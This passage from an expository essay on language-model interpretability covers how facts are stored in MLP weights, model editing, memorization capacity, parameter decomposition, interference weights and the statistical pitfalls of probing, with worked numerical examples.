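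*Why concepts are (probably) vectors* (Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues, 2024) argues that vectors can carry all the structure that human concepts need. On this view, a vector gets its meaning from its role in a computation. For example, a computer can store the fraction 3/7 as the pair (3, 7), and the rules for adding and multiplying pairs make 3 the numerator. In the same way, a vector can represent a tree if the operations on it work like operations on trees. Vector symbolic architectures supply such operations for trees, graphs and even programming languages. Vectors also allow for degrees of similarity, so "robin" can be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is.

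This shows what vectors can do in principle, but Klein's claim is about what transformers do. Piantadosi and colleagues also make binding sound too easy when they write that tying "cause" to its arguments could be as simple as adding vectors. Unless each argument's vector already marks its role, adding the vectors gives the same result for "the lightning caused the fire" and "the fire caused the lightning".

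The GPT-OSS results suggest that, at least on a small scale, a later row holds something like the structure of everything before it, a possibility Klein set aside. In all six tasks, the equation fitted best when each token's vector contained role–filler pairs for the earlier tokens as well as its own. When McCoy and colleagues tried to move "polite" from the object of a sentence to its subject, they succeeded much more often if they edited the later rows as well as the row for "polite".

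Some of their evidence supports Klein. The full-stop vectors of complex sentences fitted roles based on word order better than roles based on grammar, as we would expect if the format were a list. But when GPT-OSS turned sentences into the passive or changed their tense, edits that followed the grammar succeeded, while those that followed word order mostly failed. The format may therefore depend on the task. None of these sentences had deep nesting, and a vector of fixed length can't store trees of unlimited depth exactly. People also lose track of deeply nested sentences, so this limit alone doesn't distinguish transformers from human readers.

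## How is knowledge stored in the weights?

When a language model pairs Alice with France because the prompt says so, the pairing is in the activations and disappears when the run ends. A model can also name Paris as the capital of France when the prompt doesn't contain the answer, so training must have stored the answer in the weights.

### A matrix as a memory

The outer product that Smolensky used to bind colours to shapes can also store facts. Let a unit vector $k$, called the key, stand for a question, and a vector $v$, called the value, stand for its answer. The matrix $vk^\top$ stores the pair, because multiplying it by $k$ gives $v(k\cdot k)=v$. To store two facts, add their matrices:

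$$W = v_1k_1^\top + v_2k_2^\top, \qquad Wk_1 = v_1(k_1\cdot k_1) + v_2(k_2\cdot k_1).$$

If the keys are perpendicular, querying with $k_1$ returns exactly $v_1$. If their dot product is 0.1, it returns $v_1 + 0.1v_2$, the right answer plus a faint copy of the other. With $n$ facts, random keys in $d$ dimensions and unrelated values of length 1, the faint copies add up to noise of length about $\sqrt{n/d}$. In 4,096 dimensions, the noise has length about 0.16 for 100 facts and about 1, the same as the answer, for 4,096 facts.

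There is a better way to fill the matrix than simple addition. In the two-fact example, we can replace $k_1$ in the formula for $W$ with $q_1 = (k_1 - 0.1k_2)/0.99$, and replace $k_2$ in the same way. Now $q_1\cdot k_1 = 1$ and $q_1\cdot k_2 = 0$, so the matrix returns both answers without error. As with the reading vectors for overlapping colours, this works whenever no key is a weighted sum of the others. A matrix whose keys have $n$ dimensions can therefore store up to $n$ unrelated facts without error.

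An MLP can remove some of the noise with a threshold. Its output is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(k_i\cdot x + b_i)\,v_i,$$

where $k_i$ contains neuron $i$'s input weights, $v_i$ is the fixed vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream, and $f$ sets negative numbers to zero. With two neurons and $b_i = -0.2$, asking with $k_1$ gives sums of 0.8 and −0.1. The output is $0.8v_1$, with no trace of $v_2$.

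In 2021 Mor Geva and colleagues proposed that the MLP layers of trained transformers work as key-value memories of this kind. They found that people could usually describe what the texts that activated a neuron had in common. In lower layers the texts often shared a surface pattern, such as the same last word, and in higher layers they more often shared a topic. In the higher layers, the neuron's value vector tended to favour the word that came next in those texts. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so these results don't mean that each fact has its own neuron.

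### Moving the Eiffel Tower

In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues edited facts stored in a language model by treating an MLP's output matrix as a memory. The key was the activations of all the layer's neurons, and the value was the vector the layer adds to the residual stream.

To choose a layer, the researchers ran a prompt about a subject such as the Space Needle and added noise to the subject's embeddings until the model stopped giving the correct answer. They then restored one internal state at a time to its value from a run without noise. Restoring middle-layer states at the subject's last token did much to recover the answer, and the MLPs in those layers seemed to be responsible.

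The edit makes a chosen key $k_*$ return a new value $v_*$:

$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}.$$

Here $C$ measures how the neurons' activations vary together in ordinary text. Multiplying $W'$ by $k_*$ gives $v_*$. The output for any other key $k$ also changes slightly, by an amount proportional to $k_*^\top C^{-1}k$. The factor $C^{-1}$ keeps the total change on ordinary text as small as possible. This factor serves the same purpose as replacing $k_1$ by $q_1$. Meng and colleagues used this method to make a model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, even when they worded the question differently.

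Being able to change a fact by editing a layer is poor evidence that the model stored it there, although the edits had seemed to confirm that the middle MLP layers store such facts. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues compared, fact by fact, how well edits to a layer worked with how much restoring the clean state there had mattered. They found almost no relation, and edits often succeeded in layers where restoring the clean state had done little. A likely reason is that an edit only has to add enough of the new answer to the stream to outweigh the old one, and many layers can do that.

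### Bits per weight

Measuring how much information the weights hold is easier than locating any one fact in them. Even so, a model that reproduces part of its training data hasn't necessarily memorized it. If the data contain the value of 2¹⁰⁰, a model that can multiply may calculate it instead.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) removed this ambiguity by training small transformers on strings of random tokens, which contain nothing to generalize. If there are 2,048 equally likely tokens, each carries 11 bits, and a string of 64 carries 704. A model's probabilities can serve as a code in which a string with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. If the trained model gives the string a probability of $2^{-500}$, someone who has the model needs only 500 bits to specify the string, so the other 204 must be in the weights. Adding up these savings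 over all the training strings gives the total memorized. As the dataset grows, this total rises and then levels off, and the level it reaches is the estimate of the model's capacity.

GPT-style models stored about 3.6 bits of information per weight, and numerical precision made little difference. Models that used 16 bits for each weight stored 3.51 bits per weight on average, and models that used 32 stored 3.83, so doubling the space increased the amount stored by only 9%.

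For real text, Morris and colleagues needed a standard for what a model could predict without having seen the particular passage. They used a larger model trained on much more text, and defined the unintended memorization of a passage $x$ as

$$\max\big(0,\ \log_2 p_{\text{trained}}(x) - \log_2 p_{\text{reference}}(x)\big).$$

If the reference model needs 200 bits to encode a paragraph and the trained model needs 150, the trained model has memorized 50 bits of it. This measure is imperfect because anything the reference model has itself memorized counts as general knowledge. As the training data grew, models memorized individual passages until their capacity was full. With still more data, unintended memorization fell and the models learned patterns that apply to many passages.

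The capacity figure suggests that a large model can keep very little of its training text. At 3.6 bits each, 8 billion weights hold about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on 15 trillion tokens, which works out to about 0.002 bits per token. This is a large extrapolation, however, because the models in their table of capacities had at most 6.9 million weights.

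Other experiments have given lower figures. In 2024 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated about 2 bits per weight for facts in made-up biographies. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits per weight for small transformers that had to learn random labels. All such figures measure what training achieved on one kind of data, so none is an upper limit on what weights can store.

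### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition tries to find which weights hold which knowledge, something a capacity in bits doesn't show. It splits a trained network's weights into simple parts, and the network needs only a few of them for any one input. *Paper Summary*, by the neural network research company Goodfire, gives the example of weights that encode "Paris is the capital of France". Removing those weights should make no difference on a prompt that has nothing to do with Paris.

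Simply requiring the parts to add up to the original weights leaves many possible splits. The two-fact memory, for example, can also be written as

$$v_1k_1^\top + v_2k_2^\top = \tfrac12(v_1+v_2)(k_1+k_2)^\top + \tfrac12(v_1-v_2)(k_1-k_2)^\top.$$

If the keys are perpendicular, the split on the left uses only one part to produce the output for $k_1$, while the split on the right uses both. Preferring splits that use fewer parts per input therefore recovers the two facts.

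Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first version, called attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Each part is a full set of weights for the whole network, and training repeats these steps:

1. Run the original network on an input and use gradients to estimate how much each part contributed to the output.
2. Add up only the parts with the largest contributions and run the network with these weights.
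3. Adjust the parts so that this second output matches the original, all the parts together sum to the original weights, and each part in use involves as few layers and independent directions as possible.

APD worked on small networks where the researchers thought they knew the correct parts. In the 2022 toy model with five features in two dimensions, it found five parts, one for each arrow of the pentagon. But it scales poorly because each part takes as much memory as the whole network. Splitting a network into 1,000 parts takes 1,000 times the memory. Researchers also must choose in advance how many parts to keep in step 2, and the gradient estimates in step 1 can be badly wrong.

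### Random removals

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced these full-sized parts with rank-one matrices, which have the same form $uv^\top$ as a single stored fact. Each part responds to one direction of a layer's input and produces output along one direction. A weight matrix can be split into more of these parts than it has rows or columns, which allows for features in superposition.

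Their method, SPD, also does without a fixed number of active parts. A small helper network gives each part an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 for the current input. Training then multiplies each part by a random factor

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r, \qquad r \text{ uniform between 0 and 1}.$$

A part with importance 1 stays at full strength, while a part with importance 0 can end up anywhere between full strength and zero. The loss is lower when the parts sum to the original weights and when the outputs stay the same despite the random factors. It also includes a penalty, $\sum g^p$, that pushes every importance towards zero. The helper network can therefore assign a part low importance only if the output stays the same when that part is partly or completely removed.

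Removing all the unimportant parts at once would be too weak a test. Two parts might cancel each other, so that removing both changes nothing but removing either one ruins the output. A decomposition could also pass by having a separate part for every training example, each chosen to give the right output when all the others are off. These parts would form a lookup table with no relation to how the network works. Scaling the unimportant parts by random factors makes such a decomposition fail, because many of the other parts stay partly on.

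On the toy model, the directions of SPD's parts matched the true ones almost perfectly, and their lengths were within about 1%. APD's parts were about 10% too short. The two methods gave different results for the network with 50 neurons that was trained to apply ReLU to each of 100 features. Both found about 100 parts in its input matrix. APD also split the output matrix into 100 parts, while SPD found 50 that were always in use together and so acted as one. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD was wrong because it had to keep a badly chosen number of parts. The correct answer for this network was supposed to be known, so the disagreement suggests some caution about results on other networks, where there is no known answer to check against.

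### Weights and activations

Sparse autoencoders split up a network's activations, not the weights that produce them. A Goodfire researcher says that such methods reveal a lot about the dataset's structure, "and not so much the computations". Transcoders come closer to describing the computation, because they imitate the step from an MLP's input to its output. But a transcoder is a different and usually much wider network, so it may reach the same output in another way.

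A second toy experiment with SPD illustrates the difference. Bushnaq and colleagues gave the five-feature model an extra layer that only copies its two-dimensional input. Five features pass through this layer, so a dictionary trained on its activations could learn five latents or more. SPD, which decomposes the weights, found just two parts, the minimum for a two-dimensional copying matrix. It still found five in the matrix that compresses the features. The copying layer doesn't need a separate part for each feature because it does the same thing to all of them.

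### A whole language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to a complete but small language model with four layers and 67 million weights. They left out the embeddings, which account for more than half of the weights.

They made two main changes to SPD. Training now uses both random factors and factors that an adversary chooses, by gradient ascent, to do as much damage as possible. The importance limits still apply, so the adversary can only weaken parts that are supposed to be unimportant. They also added a penalty on parts that are often important, because some parts seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the input pointed along or against the direction that the part reads, like the two poles of a gated neuron. Ignoring constants, the penalty for a part that is fully important on $n$ tokens is $n\log_2(1+n)$.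 The penalty is 9,967 for one part used on 1,000 tokens and 8,969 in total for two parts used on 500 each, so training favours splitting the part in two.

The researchers allowed 38,912 parts, but only 9,972 stayed in use. That is fewer than the model's 12,288 MLP neurons, even though the parts also cover attention. The difference is larger in the second layer, where the attention matrices have 386 of the layer's 848 parts. If both counts use the same cut-off, that leaves about 460 parts for the layer's MLP, which has 3,072 neurons. Parts and neurons aren't strictly comparable, since a neuron has both input and output weights and a part belongs to only one matrix.

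An average of 205 parts had some importance at each token position, about 2% of those in use. They don't fully reproduce the model:

| What the model runs with | Loss | Share of the original training that reaches this loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant parts at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with some importance | 2.94 | 12% |
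| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The 205 parts give a model about as good as the original was after 12% of its training. That is still respectable, since an earlier team got 10% when it replaced just one layer of GPT-4's activations with a sparse autoencoder's version. However, such percentages depend on how efficiently each model was trained.

The other parts also matter to some extent. Bushnaq and colleagues let the adversary search for longer and measured how far the output probabilities moved. The figure was 0.8 after 20 steps, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320, compared with about 67 when every matrix is deleted. They don't think a decomposition should resist every attack, because an adversary can assemble harmful noise from circuits that really are unused. They also don't know how much resistance is enough.

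In their example, "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. A search without an adversary for the fewest parts that could produce this word found six. Four of them carry information about being female from "princess" to "lost", and two respond to the verb and favour a pronoun. With these six alone, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895, but when an adversary could set the strengths of the remaining parts, it fell below 0.0005. A search that allowed for the adversary kept 150 parts, and even then the probability fell to 0.443. The six parts are enough to produce the word, but they are a small fraction of what the model uses. Many studies of circuits also look for the smallest set that works without an adversary, so they too may understate the number of components involved.

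Unlike sparse autoencoders, the method doesn't seem to keep splitting concepts as the dictionary grows. Varying the number of available parts from half to four times the original number hardly changed how many were used. The parts were about as easy to interpret as the latents of ordinary transcoders, and reproduced the model better for a given number of active units. This advantage disappeared when Bushnaq and colleagues trained the transcoders on comparable objectives, although the transcoders then did worse on tests they hadn't been trained for.

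Because the parts are pieces of the real weights, researchers can edit them directly. One part in the third layer was active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". Bushnaq and colleagues replaced its output direction with one that makes the letter "o" more likely, and the model began to complete emoticons as surprised faces. They say they picked an easy case, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. The edit is still a useful check on the description of the part.

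All these methods assume that a network's weights are a sum of the weights for its separate jobs. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) gives a simple case where that fails. Suppose a network stores two features on one line, as +1 and −1, and has to double both. A single weight of 2 does both jobs, but adding a weight of 2 for each job would wrongly give 4. The shared weight could count as a single part, but it is less clear what the parts should be when two jobs only partly share their weights.

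### Connections that do nothing useful

A crowded residual stream creates useless or harmful connections, called interference weights, between features as well as between neurons. Researchers call the strength of any direct connection between two features a virtual weight, because the model doesn't store it as a separate number. The 0.1 in the two-fact memory is a simple example of interference.

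Olah and colleagues studied interference weights in the 2022 toy model. If $W$ is the matrix that compresses the features, entry $(i,j)$ of $W^\top W$ is the virtual weight from feature $j$ to output $i$. The network only has to copy its input, so the useful weights are on the diagonal. In the pentagon, the diagonal entries are 1, and the other entries are 0.31 or −0.81 and are all interference.

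When two networks with 100 features in 20 dimensions were trained from different random starts, the useful weights were positive in both, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Comparing two models can therefore help separate useful weights from interference. A weight's size is a less reliable guide, because in a harder version, where the network had to compute new outputs from 128 features squeezed into 16 dimensions, many useful weights were no larger than the interference.

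Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of interference. The first is the difference between a virtual weight and the weight an uncompressed model would have. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it doesn't increase the loss. Checking either takes a lot of computation, since ten million features have 100 trillion possible connections. Measures that take less computation include how often a connection is active and how large its average effect is. In the toy model, these measures didn't find every useful weight, but they were more promising for finding the weights that affected the loss most.

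In 2026, Turner and colleagues looked for interference in a one-layer language model with 2.9 million weights. They used a transcoder to find features in its MLP, then calculated the about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and possible next tokens.

In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" instead favours "utions", which can only make predictions worse because "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. This does little harm because other paths through the model lower the score of "utions", and all of them give "E" a fairly high score.

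To detect such cases, Turner and colleagues measured two things. A weight's helpfulness is the increase in loss when they remove it, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. Its effectiveness is roughly how much it changes the output probabilities, for better or worse. If a weight adds $a$ to the score of a single word with probability $p$, its effectiveness on that prediction is

$$\tfrac12 a^2p(1-p).$$

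A large weight can have almost no effect if the word it acts on is very unlikely. With invented numbers, adding 3 to the logit of a word whose probability is one in a million has an effect of 0.0000045, while adding 1 to the logit of a word with a probability of 0.3 has an effect of 0.105.

Effectiveness is much faster to measure than helpfulness and is a good substitute for it at the extremes. The most effective weights were nearly all helpful, and the least effective ones hardly mattered. Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. In the middle range, though, helpful and harmful weights had similar effectiveness and could be distinguished only by measuring helpfulness.

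The model was still complex after interference was removed. Nearly half of the connections in a random sample had positive average helpfulness. Turner and colleagues estimate that preserving 90% of the total helpfulness would still take 2.4% of the connections, or about 8 million, which is almost three times the number of weights in the model. They suspect that a better choice of features would need fewer connections.

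Researchers also don't know when they can safely ignore interference. Olah and colleagues think it probably matters less than the useful weights for judging whether a model is aligned, but they aren't fully convinced. Interference is still part of what the model computes, and one hypothesis is that it causes some adversarial examples, inputs designed to fool a network.

### Training with fewer connections

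Researchers can also train a model to have few connections, instead of sorting through them after training. In 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which nearly all the weights had to be zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed everything a model didn't need for a simple task, such as closing quoted text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with the same loss, and people could often follow them one connection at a time.

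At a given size, models with fewer non-zero weights were easier to understand but worse at predicting text. Making the models larger improved this trade-off, but the sparse models still took 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability.

Turner and colleagues report that a researcher named Drori repeated the experiment and found that the circuits, though small and easy to read, didn't always match the model's actual computation. The six parts that were enough to produce "her" had the same problem.

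## Does reading information from a vector show that the network represents it?

Researchers usually find out what a vector contains by training a probe, a small classifier, on the activations. Probes supplied much of the evidence that transformers track line lengths, game boards and who did what to whom. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations $h$, adds an offset and turns the result into a probability:

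$$p = \sigma(w\cdot h+b), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

To train the probe, researchers run labelled examples through the network, save the vectors, and adjust $w$ and $b$ to raise the probability of the correct labels, keeping the network's own weights fixed. They then score the probe on examples not used in training.

The simplest version, the mass-mean probe, sets $w$ to the difference between the average vectors of the two classes. Suppose two grammatical sentences have the vectors (1, 2) and (2, −1), and two ungrammatical ones have (−2, 0) and (−1, −1). The averages are (1.5, 0.5) and (−1.5, −0.5), so $w$ = (3, 1), and $b$ can be zero. A new sentence at (1, −1) gets a sum of 2 and a probability of 0.88 of being grammatical. Another at (0, −1) gets a sum of −1 and a probability of 0.27. If both are grammatical, the probe's accuracy on this test is 50%.

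### Probing for random labels

A probe's high score may reflect what the probe itself learned more than what the network computed. Transformers almost never give two texts the same vector, so a large enough probe trained on enough examples could learn to read nearly any property of a text from its vector.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn this way. They studied ELMo, an early language model whose vectors predict parts of speech very well. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45, so that "the" might always count as a plural noun. ELMo can't have learned these tags from text, so a probe can get them right only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task, and the gap between the two accuracies selectivity:

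| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The first two probes have similar accuracy, but the larger one is much better at memorizing. Considering selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may be slightly higher on the first layer because that layer makes it easier to tell words apart.

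Control tasks have problems too. In English, "love" is a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in a control task it always has the same tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the ideal solution is therefore to memorize each word's tag, which makes the task very unlike language. The control score also depends partly on how clearly the network's vectors identify words, and not only on the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the vectors came from a random network.

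### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the brain whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, and at the usual 5% threshold about one test in 20 comes out positive by chance.

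*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar result for BERT, an older language model, with all its weights set at random. Some patterns in its activations correlated with whether a film review was positive. A standard correction for multiple tests should remove these correlations. The harder cases are probes that are far more accurate than guessing but no more accurate than they would be on a random network.

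To detect such cases, the paper proposes training the same probe on $B$ random versions of the network and calculating

$$\hat p = \frac{1+\text{number of random networks that score at least as high}}{B+1}.$$

If three of 100 random networks match the trained one, $\hat p$ = 4/101 ≈ 0.04. The researchers applied this test to three kinds of probe:

- **Sentiment of film reviews.** Every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks.
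- **Parts of speech.** Only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks, and by much less than they beat guessing.
- **Locations of places.** In Pythia-160m, a small language model, the embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%. The trained layers improved on the embeddings slightly, and the last ones were clearly better than random layers.

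A random network can do so well because it scrambles its input without destroying the information in it. A review that contains "boring" still gets a different vector from one that contains "wonderful", and a probe can learn the difference. The probe's better-than-chance accuracy was therefore poor evidence that BERT had learned about sentiment. BERT may still have learned something about it, since probes on its later layers did tend to do better than probes on the random network.

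Sparse autoencoders, which rebuild activations from a few learned directions, need the same check. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. For 100 latents from each autoencoder, a language model wrote an explanation of what activates the latent. It then used the explanation to try to identify which passages had the activating words correctly highlighted. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, and they fell to near chance only when the researchers gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared. In the smallest models, the random copies scored lower than the trained ones.

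The explanations for the random networks may have been correct. Even a random network starts from the same vector each time a word appears, so a latent can respond to that word and a language model can describe it correctly. In the trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while in the random copies they still mostly responded to one or a few. The scores didn't reflect this difference, so Heap and colleagues recommend measuring how abstract the latents are, as well as comparing them with those in random networks.

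### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* goes further and proposes treating every explanation of a network as a statistical estimate. Researchers would first state which questions $q$ about the network the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure error. The best explanation $e$ is then the one with the lowest average error,

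$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[D\big(\text{network's answer to } q,\ \text{answer predicted by } e\big)\Big],$$

where $D$ measures how far apart the two answers are. Probe accuracy is a special case. Researchers would also report how uncertain the estimate is and test it against stated alternatives, called nulls. Different nulls answer different questions. Shuffling the labels tests whether a probe found more than noise, randomizing all the weights tests whether training mattered, and randomizing everything except the embeddings tests whether the later layers added anything.

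Low error doesn't show that an explanation is correct if several incompatible explanations achieve it. Suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces the output perfectly, and so does one containing only B. The two circuits are the same size, so preferring smaller circuits doesn't help. But if someone sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, whereas the circuit with only B outputs 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish the candidate explanations.

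Under the proposal, researchers could still choose questions that favour the explanation they like, but they would have to disclose the choice. That would be an improvement on reporting an accuracy alone.

### Word counts and unfamiliar texts

Random networks aren't the only useful comparison. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports a probe that tells which of ten emotions a text describes:

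| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Probe on the token embeddings | 54.5% |
| Classifier using weighted word counts | 54.6% |
| Probe on layer 11 | 63.6% |

The probe beats guessing by 53.6 percentage points, but counting words alone would achieve 44.6 of them, leaving a difference of nine. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed measuring this kind of difference directly, as the amount a vector adds to the baseline information. Using the identity of each word as the baseline, they found that information about parts of speech remained accessible in deeper layers than earlier work had suggested.

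*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) describes a probe whose R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 on unfamiliar data. The network's vectors might have become worse, or the new data might have carried less information about the quantity the probe predicts. To distinguish these explanations, we need a floor and a ceiling for each dataset. The floor is the score possible without the network, and the ceiling is the best score the data allow.

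Testing a probe on another kind of data can also show that it has learned the wrong feature. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) tested probes that predict how well language learners write. On texts from other collections, the probes' average agreement with the correct grades fell from 0.587 to 0.379, and their lead over a baseline shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. They seem to have relied on the language and topic of a text, which happened to correlate with the grades in the training data. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tested a probe for whether a model's answers are reliable. Its score fell from 0.58 to 0.29 on new datasets and to 0.25 on a different task. The factuality direction that reversed during a conversation failed in a similar way, except that the context changed while the topic stayed the same.

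### Grammar in 25 models

A probe with good controls can still establish a lot. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (Li and Kim, 2026) tests whether the last hidden layer separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion weights. Li and Kim chose the mass-mean probe, which can memorize little because it only compares two averages. They subtracted each token's average vector from the vectors for that token to keep the probe from merely detecting which token a vector came from.

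The researchers fitted each probe on 1,600 sentences, repeated this 100 times with different samples, and did the same with shuffled labels. A probe counted as successful only if it beat the shuffled version by a statistically significant margin of at least five percentage points. They based the five-point threshold on a further control. In "These dogs likes to jump", the error first appears at "likes", so a probe applied to "dogs" should fail to distinguish this sentence from "These dogs like to jump". Across the datasets, probes applied just before the error scored between 2.6 points below the shuffled version and 1.7 points above it.

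The English sentences came from 203 datasets covering many grammatical constructions. Li and Kim often fitted a probe on sentences that break one rule and tested it on sentences that break another. The probes clearly separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in a wide range of models and across many constructions. In further tests, other properties, such as plausibility or truth, couldn't fully account for the separation. The probes also worked to some extent across languages. It would be hard to explain all this by memorization or by one accidental correlation, so many of these models very probably have a direction for grammaticality in general.

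*Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a failed probe is weak evidence that a property is absent, because it only shows that the property isn't linearly readable at the chosen point. All 25 models give grammatical sentences higher probabilities than ungrammatical ones more often than chance, so a model whose probe fails may handle each construction separately, or use a code that a weighted sum can't read.

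### Information that doesn't reach the answer

Even a general, well-controlled direction may have no effect on what the network does. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared probes with models' own answers about whether a person or an AI had written a German text. In six open models and their post-trained versions (trained further to be assistants), the probes separated the two kinds of text well. The models' answers did not, and they often ranked the human texts as more likely to be AI-written than the AI texts. A general reluctance to answer "AI" can't explain this, because it would lower every text's score without reversing the order of the texts.

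Commercial models had a similar problem in a pilot test. GPT-5.4 labelled at most 7% of its own messages as AI-written, and Claude Opus 4.6 labelled at most 14% of its own.

A simple classifier based on short word sequences also separated the German texts, so the probes may have picked up on differences in wording rather than anything like a concept of authorship. Laubrock's second test, which involved judging whether statements were true, including negated ones, is more informative. Probes did this almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered poorly until they were post-trained. The probe results alone would have shown almost no difference between models that answered well and models that didn't.

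A probe can also read different information from what the model uses to answer the same question. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing autoencoder features that mattered only for the probe changed 6% of a model's true-or-false answers. Removing features that mattered for both the probe and the model changed 13% to 27%, depending on how many were removed, and removing random features changed 1%.

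### Three criteria for representation

Philosophers have tried to say what else a state needs to count as a representation. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) gives three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property.

The first is information. If $Z$ is the property and $h$ the vector, the information that one carries about the other is the uncertainty about $Z$ minus the uncertainty that remains once we know $h$. A probe's average loss can't be lower than that remaining uncertainty, so

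$$I(Z;h) = H(Z)-H(Z\mid h) \ \ge\ H(Z)-\text{loss}.$$

If half the sentences have a plural subject, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit. A probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits then shows that the vectors carry at least 0.8 bits about whether the subject is singular or plural. Carrying information about a property is the only one of Harding's criteria that a successful probe addresses.

The second criterion is that the network uses the information, so it must do its task worse if someone removes the information and leaves the rest of the vector alone. Testing this requires an intervention, which is difficult because nobody knows how the later layers read the vector. Harding's solution is to remove the information for every simple, successful probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers. Probes therefore also help researchers decide what an intervention should change.

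The third is that the state can be wrong. Harding imagines a model that classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if a state can stand for "verb" when the word is a noun. When a probe labels "waltzes" a verb, the error may be in the network or in the probe, so the probe's mistakes don't show that the state is wrong. A better test is to correct the state and see whether the network's answer improves.

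*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats the third criterion as redundant for beliefs, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops it. The 2025 paper also objects that Harding ties representation to one task at a time, which makes the concept less useful for general explanations. But the possibility of error does matter in some cases. For example, whether the factuality direction was wrong about chakras depends on whether it represents the truth or the speaker's beliefs.

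In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière add a historical condition. To represent something, a state must carry information about it, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because carrying that information helped the system succeed. A random network therefore represents nothing, however well a probe can read it, because its states were never selected for the information they carry. Comparing a trained network with a random one is thus both a statistical precaution and a rough test of whether training shaped the state at all.

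Like Mallory, Williams (2025) argues in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that a resemblance to the world counts as representation only if the system uses it. Williams adds that this use must explain the system's success. A model's arrangement of colours or cities might resemble the real one by coincidence, or because both resemble some third structure. Word statistics are an obvious candidate, because the raw embeddings in Pythia-160m already contained a lot of geographic information.

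Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, distinguishes two notions of representation. In the functional sense, an internal state represents by affecting behaviour. In the relational sense, a model represents a target by corresponding to it. A deep network represents its target in the relational sense because its inputs and outputs stand for things in the world, but Duede sees no good evidence that its units, layers and weights stand for particular aspects of the target. A network would then be like the grids of simple rules that physicists once used to simulate fluids, which reproduce the overall flow even though their parts correspond to nothing in a real fluid.

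One of Duede's examples is a network that predicts the energy of chemical compounds. Its developers reported that the first layer grouped elements as the periodic table does and that later layers represented interactions between them. Duede replies that this reading assumes the layers represent such things, when it should prove that they do.

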